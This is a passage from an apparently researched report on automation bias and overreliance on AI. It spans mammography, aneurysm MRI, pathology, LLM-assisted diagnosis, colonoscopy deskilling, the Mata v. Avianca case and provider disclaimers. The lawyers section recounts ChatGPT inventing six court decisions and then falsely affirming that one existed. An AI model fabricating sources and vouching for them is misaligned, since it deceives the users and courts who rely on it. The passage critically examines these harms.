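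Gaze data can also help explain how a reader missed a cancer. The reader may never have looked at it, may have glanced over it without noticing anything odd, or may have studied it and decided it was harmless. In the first case, the reader left the search to the software, while in the last, the reader searched properly but relied on the software to resolve a doubt. Reminding people to search the whole image might help in the first case but probably not in the last.

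On the cancers the AI missed, Taib and colleagues recorded fixations, or moments when the gaze rests on one place, at a rate of 0.44 per second with AI and 0.47 without. The difference is less than one fixation over 25 seconds, the median reading time for cases without marks. On cases with false marks, fixations shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds with AI.

The researchers interpret the 6% drop in the rate of fixations as a sign that readers searched less and so missed lesions. That is possible, but the drop seems too small to account for such a large loss of sensitivity on its own. The figure also covers the whole case, so it does not show whether readers looked at the tumour. They may have looked at many of the tumours and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

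In another eye-tracking study, Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and found that they were more accurate with AI, the Radiological Society of North America reports. With AI, the radiologists also spent longer looking at lesions and covered less of the breast, according to a summary in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*. This is efficient if the AI's marks are right, but it leaves less chance of noticing a tumour elsewhere. In that paper's own pilot on chest X-rays, however, readers looked at more of the lungs when the software drew boxes around lesions. They found the lesions sooner but took longer overall.

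### False alarms and experience

A false mark is easier to check than a missing one because the reader knows where to look, but the check works only if the reader can recognise what is there. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, using a commercial system for detecting aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst and bleed into the brain.

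Nine radiologists read 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Three were residents with 6 to 12 months in neuroradiology, three board-certified radiologists, and three board-certified neuroradiologists. In half of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless as an aneurysm, usually a looping vessel or the slightly widened start of a branch. The researchers told the radiologists to look at the AI's marks first.

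Each group gave 30 ratings of the falsely marked spots in each condition:

| Group | Rated "certainly not" an aneurysm, without AI | With AI | Recommended a follow-up MRI, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Radiologists | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Neuroradiologists | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

Only the residents' changes were statistically significant. The false marks did not lead any group to recommend catheter angiography more often, which is a more invasive test.

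The AI also helped the residents, who found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with AI. With three residents and 12 aneurysms, that is 11 more correct detections, but the residents also made 12 more unnecessary MRI recommendations. Most patients would probably consider the extra detections worth the unnecessary recommendations.

The experiment's results would look much worse in practice, because half of the scans the researchers chose showed an aneurysm, whereas only about 2% of people have one. Kim and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5% for such systems. Among 1,000 people, an AI with those figures would flag about 18 of the 20 with an aneurysm and 162 of the 980 without one. If residents reacted to these false alarms as they did in the experiment, they would recommend roughly 65 unnecessary MRIs and find at most six more aneurysms than they would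 without the AI.

The neuroradiologists' resistance may not carry over to the clinic either. Two of the nine readers said they would feel compelled to follow up on a flagged finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Many also assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and worried little about aneurysms it might miss. Kim and colleagues did not test missed aneurysms, but a similar assumption could have misled the breast screening readers.

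Experience had a less clear effect in an experiment with radiographers, who take X-rays and in Britain sometimes report on them. For *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) recruited 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers online. Each participant looked at three examinations of an arm or hand, drawn from a set of 21, and decided whether anything was wrong. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, followed by its yes-or-no answer and its confidence. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. On one abnormal examination, it gave the wrong answer with 99.3% confidence.

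When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4%, and radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. When it was right, accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points among students and 14.7 among radiographers. The improvement with correct AI was statistically significant across all participants, but the decline with wrong AI, based on only 92 final decisions, was not shown to be. Many participants used their phones, where a faint fracture could be hard to see.

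Students said they changed their minds after 32.7% of the AI's answers, compared with 19.3% for radiographers. Trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale in both groups during the study, so some participants had evidently noticed that it performed poorly.

Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, studied residents' use of AI without planting errors in its output. Ten residents each rated 223 breasts alone, then reviewed them four weeks later with a commercial AI's output and their own first ratings. They changed the rating in only 9.7% of 2,230 readings. Measured against the opinion of two experts, their sensitivity for suspicious cases rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. The study had no second unaided reading for comparison, so some of these changes may have come from simply looking twice.

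### Persuasive explanations and treatment decisions

A large language model can explain its suggestion, unlike a tool that gives only a mark or a score. The explanation might help a reader spot a mistake, or it might make the mistake more convincing. Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten readers and 100 chest imaging cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. GPT-5 was given radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time. GPT-4o, an older model, was given the images themselves and was right 27% of the time.

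Better explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but also more likely to accept incorrect ones (odds ratio 1.71). If readers accepted 30% of wrong answers that came with a weak explanation, this odds ratio means they would accept about 42% with a better one. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept incorrect suggestions (odds ratio 0.54).

In one case, involving a woman with a mass in her chest wall, the model suggested the wrong tumour but described the mass's position and appearance on CT persuasively, and four of five readers accepted its answer. In another case, three of five readers initially had the wrong diagnosis. The model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, and explained which signs pointed to it, and all five readers then chose the right answer.

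The researchers did not randomly assign good and bad explanations to the same suggestion, so the explanations may not be the only cause of the errors. A wrong diagnosis that fits most of the evidence is easier to explain well, and readers might have found it tempting even without an explanation.

Wrong advice can also affect what a doctor does after interpreting the findings. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 residents written descriptions, without images, of 15 invented breast cases. Each description came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk and a short interpretation. Each case had two versions, one with correct AI advice and one with wrong advice, and each resident saw only one of them. The residents assigned a BI-RADS category and then chose between routine screening,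 short-term follow-up, more imaging and biopsy.

Ten of the residents were in their first three years of training. They chose the correct next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers, this fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation. Their accuracy barely changed, falling from 90.7% to 89.3%.

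Residents chose the correct BI-RADS category in 93 cases where the AI's estimate was wrong, but in 18 of them (19.4%) they still followed the AI to the wrong next step. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that residents can categorise a finding independently and then defer to the AI when deciding what to do about it. For example, a resident might recognise a description as benign but order a biopsy because the AI put the risk of cancer at 70%.

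The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The experiment had no condition without AI, so some residents may simply not have known the correct next step. The researchers report that the reverse, a wrong category with the right next step, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations, but that figure is inconsistent with their totals. Residents chose the right next step in 101 of the 150 cases with wrong estimates. At most 75 of those can also have had the right category, so at least 26 of the 150 (17%) had a wrong category and the right next step. The experiment shows that junior residents made worse decisions with wrong advice than with right advice, but it doesn't show that treatment decisions are especially vulnerable.

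### Why the effects differ so much

The table below gives the main results for wrong advice. The results vary partly because the researchers used different comparisons, which the last column lists.

| Experiment | AI error | Result with wrong AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | Unmarked cancer | 21% detected | 46%, other readers without CAD |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong BI-RADS rating | 19.8% to 45.5% correct | 79.7% to 82.3%, other images with correct AI |
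| Bernstein and colleagues | Cancer labelled normal | 20.7% to 33.0% missed | 2.7%, no AI |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Healthy patient labelled abnormal | 80.5% to 86.0% false alarms | 51.4%, no AI |
| Taib and colleagues | Unmarked cancer | 39% detected | 71%, no AI |
| Taib and colleagues | False mark | 39% cleared | 21%, no AI |
| Rainey and colleagues | Wrong yes-or-no answer | 49.4% (students) and 64.3% (radiographers) correct | 59.0% and 68.6%, no AI |
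| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Wrong risk estimate | 45.3% (junior) and 89.3% (senior) chose the right next step | 77.3% and 90.7%, correct AI |

The largest drop, in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, comes from comparing wrong advice with right advice. It includes both the harm of wrong advice and the benefit of right advice, so it should be larger than a drop measured against working without AI. This makes it a poor estimate of what a hospital would lose by introducing AI.

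The results are most consistent for cancers that the AI missed. All three experiments that compared reading these cases with and without AI found that readers missed more of the cancers when they used it, even though the experiments spanned two decades and used different software, images and readers. Unaided readers found fewer than half of these cancers in Alberdi and colleagues' experiment but almost all of them in Bernstein and colleagues', so the problem isn't limited to cancers that are hard to spot.

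False alarms had more varied effects. Neuroradiologists could dismiss a looping vessel because they knew what one looked like, and breast screening readers cleared more healthy women when the AI had marked something. The radiologists reading chest X-rays usually accepted the false alarm. A shadow on a single X-ray can be hard to rule out even on close inspection, and ordering a CT scan is a cautious response to doubt. Readers also have a reason to accept alarms more easily, because an unnecessary scan is much less harmful than a missed finding that could kill the patient.

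Readers' first impressions of the AI may also matter, as may whether they answer before seeing its output. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct AI ratings, while Rainey and colleagues used an AI that was wrong on 43% of the examinations. Rainey's participants and Cîrlig and colleagues' residents had to answer before seeing the AI's output, and both groups made fairly modest changes to their answers. No experiment here varied these conditions separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

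Less experienced readers were usually more susceptible, but studies defined "experienced" very differently. The senior residents who resisted wrong risk estimates had at most five years of training. Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced radiologists averaged 15 years of experience and still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI was wrong. The task may matter more than a few additional years of practice, since it seems unlikely that the residents were better at their jobs. They had a written description of the findings and chose between a few broad options, whereas the radiologists had to interpret an image and pick the exact category.

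There is also less evidence that experience protects radiologists when AI misses a cancer than when it raises a false alarm. The screening readers who lost 32 points of sensitivity had a median of 14 years' experience, though little with AI. Experts are clearly not immune, but they might still do better than novices. None of these experiments compared the two groups on cancers that the AI had left unmarked.

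AI can do more good than harm even if it makes readers much less likely to find the cancers it misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, the AI flags 48 of 60 cancers and misses 12. If it lowered readers' sensitivity on those 12 by 32 percentage points, they would miss about four cancers they would have found alone. To offset this, it would have to raise their sensitivity on the 48 flagged cancers by about 8 percentage points. That seems achievable, at least for readers who miss a fair number of cancers alone, and Gommers and colleagues did find better accuracy overall. But even when average accuracy improves, some women may have cancers missed that a radiologist working alone would have found.

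## Overreliance among other specialists, lawyers and patients

Radiologists who read scans with AI found fewer of the cancers the AI missed than they would have alone. If this reflects how people respond to advice in general, it should also appear in other kinds of work. The evidence outside radiology is thinner and more mixed. Experiments have tested pathologists and other physicians, but the evidence on colonoscopy comes mostly from clinic records, and the evidence on lawyers comes from cases in which a court caught them.

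### Pathologists

Pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, routinely estimate what percentage of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, because a genetic test on the sample needs enough tumour DNA to work. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long, so pathologists estimate by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

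In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology professionals, more than half with over 15 years of experience, make this estimate for 20 images. They first worked without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a real AI system, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

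The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%, someone who had been right alone switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, someone who had been wrong alone switched to the correct side after seeing a correct AI estimate. By this measure, people who switched sides to follow the AI were wrong slightly more often than they were right. But the AI reduced the average error in people's estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

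The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the pathologist was wrong from the start, so it is not the share of correct judgements that the AI overturned. Calculating R, the share of wrong AI answers that people resist when they were initially right, requires the number of estimates where the pathologist was initially right and the AI was wrong, which Rosbach and colleagues do not report. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the 25% threshold for a quarter of the images, for example, the 38 switches would be 27% of the 140 estimates made with wrong advice.

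*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised crossover trial of AI for diagnosing lung tissue, reports a much lower figure. Pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer and became less accurate as a result in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong only 120 times, so it misled pathologists in 10% of the cases where it could have. The pathologists in the two experiments may have been about equally easy to mislead, and the difference between 7% and 0.2% may mostly reflect how often the AI was wrong.

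The AI may also not have caused some of the 38 switches. A pathologist who estimates 23% one day could easily estimate 27% two weeks later. Rosbach and colleagues did not have anyone make a second estimate without AI, so they can't say how many people would have crossed the threshold anyway.

#### Anchoring and time pressure

Because the answers were percentages, the experiment could also measure anchoring. A common measure is the "weight of advice":

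weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate)

The weight is 0 if a person ignores the AI and 1 if they adopt its number. For example, a pathologist first estimates that a sample is 22% tumour, when it is really 20%. After seeing an AI estimate of 40%, the pathologist settles on 31%. That is a move of 9 points across an 18-point gap, so the weight is 0.5. The sample now wrongly appears to have enough tumour DNA for the test, even though the pathologist rejected the AI's number.

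In a statistical model of all 560 estimates, the AI's number had a weight of 0.44 and the person's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55. Rosbach and colleagues cite research finding that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards another person's advice, and they interpret the higher figure for AI as anchoring. However, giving independent advice a weight of about half is sensible if it is roughly as good as your own judgement, so a weight of 0.44 isn't a mistake in itself. The better evidence of a problem is that people still moved towards the AI's estimate, though less strongly, when it was worse than their own. Even this is uncertain, because people might have changed some estimates in the same direction after a second look without AI.

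There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and such a wide spread, this difference could easily be chance. The evidence that people relied on the AI more when rushed is stronger. A related measure of reliance, which also runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant but small increase. The ten-second timer is also artificial. In a laboratory, pathologists are rushed because samples pile up all day, and they can choose which ones to spend longer on.

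Participants relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been more confident in their unaided estimates, but they relied on it more if they felt more confident while using it. That confidence may have come from the AI agreeing with them or from having just adopted its answer, so confidence in an AI-assisted answer is weak evidence that anyone has checked it.

### Doctors who consult language models

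Unlike the systems above, language models give reasons for their advice, and doctors can choose whether to consult them. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested the effect of wrong advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

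Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group.

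These averages cover all six cases, but the recommendations were wrong in only three. If the physicians did equally well on the other three, their scores on the cases with wrong recommendations were about 28 points lower. The loss was probably larger among physicians who read the flawed advice, since some participants never consulted it.

Like Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, the trial had no group without AI, so the difference also includes the benefit of correct advice. The trial also doesn't show that training is useless, because everyone had taken the course and untrained physicians might have done worse.

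In a follow-up trial with the same kind of cases, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they also saw accuracy ratings for the AI's advice, so at least some of the errors were avoidable.

Doctors can also rely too little on a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians would have scored much higher if they had copied its answers, at least on those written cases.

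#### When the AI cites its sources

Having a language model cite sources is an obvious way to make it easier to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering questions about skin disease. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

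Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Because everyone answered alone first, the experiment gives both measures of reliance in the strict sense:

| | All cases | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers adopted (A) | 110 of 171 (64%) | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
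| Wrong AI answers resisted (R) | 31 of 48 (65%) | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians thought a source supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. When they saw no support, they nearly always kept it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad sources. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the source more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately.

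Checking the source was still a reasonable strategy. When most physicians thought the source supported CORA's answer, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% on the other questions. But wrong answers with plausible sources passed this check, and physicians then had little reason to keep looking.

The same data suggest that the physicians followed CORA too rarely overall. Judging from the counts Chanda and colleagues report, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians' final answers were right about five percentage points less often. When they and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, the physicians rejected 31 of its wrong answers and 61 of its right ones. Telling them to be more sceptical might have saved some of the 17 correct answers they gave up, but they could also have lost some of the 110 they gained.

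### Colonoscopy and the loss of unaided skill

All of these experiments measure reliance over a few hours at most, so they can't show whether months of working with AI make people worse at the task without it, a concern known as deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and removes growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. AI software analyzes the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

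Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged about 28 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

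They found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Bengio and colleagues appear to be summarising this study when they write that clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours.

#### What else could explain the drop

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed between the two periods. To do that, the researchers would have needed similar centres that did not introduce AI during the same months. Assigning some dates to AI and others to no AI doesn't solve this, because the "before" group was not part of that assignment.

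Patients in the second period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, and more of them were men. Adenomas are more common in older people and in men, so the change in age would lower the detection rate and the change in sex would raise it. Age alone could not plausibly have caused the drop. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points, far more than a three-year change in the median suggests. The drop also remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

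The researchers could not adjust for poorly recorded differences between patients. For example, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of them. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382, including those done with AI, in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, considers the missing inspection times important and thinks some differences between the patient groups probably remained after adjustment.

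Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. In randomised trials, this kind of software usually raises detection. The doctors' skills may have declined so much that AI only partly made up for it, or the second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first explanation, though their data can't rule out the second. They suggest that some trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

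Not every measure declined. The average number of advanced adenomas per patient, which are more likely than other adenomas to become cancer, was almost the same in both periods. The doctors found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second, but cancers are too rare for that comparison to mean much.

If AI caused the drop, the doctors may have got used to letting the software search and paid less attention on days when it was off. "Deskilling" may be the wrong word for this, since doctors with decades of practice seem unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognise a polyp. A lapse in attention may also be much quicker to reverse than a loss of skill.

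#### Attempts to replicate it

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested whether the effect lasts. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they had it, and after it was removed. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

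| | Before AI | With AI | After AI's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. Experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their starting level (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). In Poland the figure was 0.69, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible.

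The two studies don't directly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would fit the idea of an attention habit. The Norwegian outcome also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would miss a decline in detecting only those. And the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, which may mean they never relied on it much and so had no reason to get worse.

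The Norwegian trial has the same weakness as the Polish study, since it compares different periods without a control group. Inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, but the study's length makes it even harder to separate the effect of AI from ordinary learning.

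In a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, AI raised adenoma detection among doctors of all skill levels, as Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*. Forty-two hospitals were randomly selected to receive AI devices, and 97 others served as controls. The study measured performance with AI, so it does not settle whether using AI makes doctors worse at working without it. Researchers could find out by switching the devices off on randomly chosen days and comparing the results with those of the control hospitals over the same period.

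So far, the evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse at unaided colonoscopy comes mainly from one study, and its result has several other plausible explanations. The concern still matters, because doctors need their unaided skill when the software is unavailable. They also need it when the software is running, because only they can find a polyp it misses.

### Lawyers

Checking is much easier for lawyers, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up the earlier court decisions they cite in minutes. Language models sometimes invent decisions with realistic names, dates and quotations, and lawyers have repeatedly submitted them to courts.

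The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023. Roberto Mata sued the airline, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz, who had practised for about 30 years, used ChatGPT to find decisions against that argument, and a colleague signed the resulting brief, which cited six decisions that did not exist.

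Schwartz had several reasons to check. Federal court rules require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they file a document. ChatGPT's opening screen at the time carried a warning that it might occasionally generate incorrect information. Avianca's lawyers then wrote that they could not find several of the cases, and the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT and asked whether one of the cases was real. The reply was that it was, and that he could find it in the main legal databases. He put together extracts that ChatGPT had written, and the colleague who had signed the brief filed them.

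Schwartz told Judge Castel that he had thought of ChatGPT as a kind of search engine, and had assumed that the missing cases were unpublished or hard to find. He said it had not occurred to him that ChatGPT could make cases up. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

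This is overreliance even in the strict sense, since a lawyer doing ordinary legal research would not have cited cases that don't exist. Schwartz did check the cases, but by asking the system that had produced them. A general warning that output may be incorrect would not have told him that this was the wrong way to check.

The problem continued after the publicity. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It is hard to judge lawyers' carelessness from the number of entries, because many of the cases involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a decision. Nobody knows how many filings were prepared with AI and contained no errors, so the database cannot provide an error rate. It also leaves out invented material that no court noticed. Misdescriptions of real decisions may be among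 the hardest errors to notice, because a lawyer has to read the decision to catch them, not just confirm that it exists.

### Patients

Patients have begun asking chatbots to interpret their scans and reports, though they usually have neither the training to judge the answers nor a database to check them against.

In an experiment by Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, lay readers trusted inaccurate AI medical answers. Someone who is ill might read an answer more carefully than a participant in an experiment, ask follow-up questions or call a doctor, but fear could also make them more inclined to believe a reassuring answer. More accurate models would mislead patients less often but would not help them notice errors.

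Trusting a chatbot's wrong answer does not always leave a patient worse off, since some patients would have believed something equally wrong after an internet search. Without a chatbot, patients often search online, ask a relative or wait two weeks for an appointment, and any of these may be worse.

### Who can check, and who finds out

These groups differ in how hard it is to check an AI answer and in how likely anyone is to discover a mistake.

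| Who relies on AI | How they can check it | Cost of the check | Who may discover an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist | Count the cells | Too slow for routine use | Often nobody |
| Physician using a language model | Consult references, order tests or ask a colleague | Minutes to days | The physician, if the patient does not improve |
| Doctor performing a colonoscopy | Search the bowel lining independently | Continuous attention during the procedure | Another doctor, perhaps years later |
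| Lawyer | Look up and read the cited decision | Minutes | The opposing lawyer or the judge |
| Patient | Ask a clinician | A wait, and often a fee | The patient, if their condition gets worse |

The effort of checking is not the only reason people accept wrong answers. Lawyers accept them too, even though skipping a ten-minute case lookup risks a fine and public embarrassment. Schwartz's explanation suggests that he badly misjudged what kind of error was possible. Easy checks help only people who realise they need them and know which ones to use.

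In court, opposing lawyers have a strong interest in finding mistakes, a safeguard that medicine mostly lacks. Avianca's lawyers looked for the invented cases because discrediting them helped their client. No one has a similar incentive to recheck a normal colonoscopy, and doing so would mean repeating the procedure. Invented citations may therefore be the most visible form of overreliance but not the most common or harmful.

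Whether a mistake is discovered also affects whether people learn from it. A lawyer whose opponent exposes an invented case finds out within weeks what went wrong. A doctor who misses an adenoma because the software drew no box may never hear about it, since any resulting cancer could take years to develop and the patient might go elsewhere for treatment. Patients who follow a chatbot's bad advice may notice that they are getting worse, but they could easily blame the disease. Their medical records won't link the decline to the chatbot unless they tell a doctor they used it.

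## What providers' warnings say, and who is held responsible for errors

ChatGPT's opening screen carried a warning when Steven Schwartz used the chatbot to find the cases that turned out not to exist. AI companies now warn users in many other places, including at the bottom of the chat window and in the contracts that hospitals sign. Some of these warnings could help a person decide what to check, while others mainly affect who pays for errors when nobody checked.

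### Where the warnings appear

ChatGPT has displayed the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." near the text box, and Claude and Gemini have displayed similar ones. The warning is the same whether the user asks for a recipe or uploads a chest X-ray, so it does not indicate which answers are likely to be wrong, and the user has to decide what is important.

A disclaimer inside an answer can be more specific, because the model writes it as part of the answer. It may state that the model is not a doctor, or advise the user to see one. A model may also warn the user by refusing to answer, but refusals can be erratic. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* (2026) tested four chatbots by asking them to recommend remedies. Refusals came mainly from one chatbot and clustered on certain dates, so they probably had more to do with changes to the model than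 with the patient's complaint. The researchers often found a way round them.

The bluntest warnings are in terms of use. OpenAI has users accept that they rely on its output at their "sole risk", according to *Provision record*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Google has told users in its terms not to rely on its services for medical, legal or financial advice. Microsoft's terms for its Copilot assistant included the sentence "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only", TechBriefly (2026) reported in April. Microsoft had launched Copilot Health, a health assistant for consumers, the month before. The company called the phrase "legacy language" and promised to change it.

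Business customers accept a more explicit duty. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for evaluating their accuracy, with human review "as appropriate". A hospital that signs these terms must decide how much review is appropriate.

Companies also publish usage policies, which list what customers may do with a model. In October 2025, OpenAI reworded its policy to bar "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Read literally, this would stop a patient from asking ChatGPT what her own MRI scan means for her treatment. The law firm Baker Donelson pointed out that ChatGPT would still answer her, and read the change as essentially an attempt to limit liability. OpenAI told CTV News that the rule was not new and that ChatGPT would keep helping people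 "understand legal and health information".

Anthropic classes medical diagnosis and patient care as high-risk uses that "require a qualified professional to review any AI-assisted content or decision", according to a spokesperson's statement published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Health products also carry notices. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it described the product as a support for medical care that is unsuitable for diagnosis or treatment. That boundary is hard to keep in practice, because a patient who asks what an abnormal result could mean is asking for something very close to a diagnosis.

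The FDA reviews the intended-use statement of each medical device it clears. The statement for Transpara, ScreenPoint Medical's software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms, describes it as an aid for physicians and instructs them not to base decisions about a patient on its analysis alone. Unlike a chatbot's notice, this statement also restricts the seller. ScreenPoint would need a new authorisation to market the software in the United States as a replacement for the radiologist.

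### Disclaimers in models' answers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often models add a disclaimer to a medical answer. They collected 500 questions that patients commonly search for, 100 in each of five areas: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health, and test results. They also collected 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 images of skin conditions, and asked about each in a patient's words, such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They gave each model every question and image three times between February and April 2025.

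An answer counted only if it stated explicitly that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to consult a doctor did not count.

The share of answers to questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. For images, Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The table compares an older model from each of four companies with the same company's 2025 model.

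| Company | Questions, older model | Questions, 2025 model | Mammograms, older model | Mammograms, 2025 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
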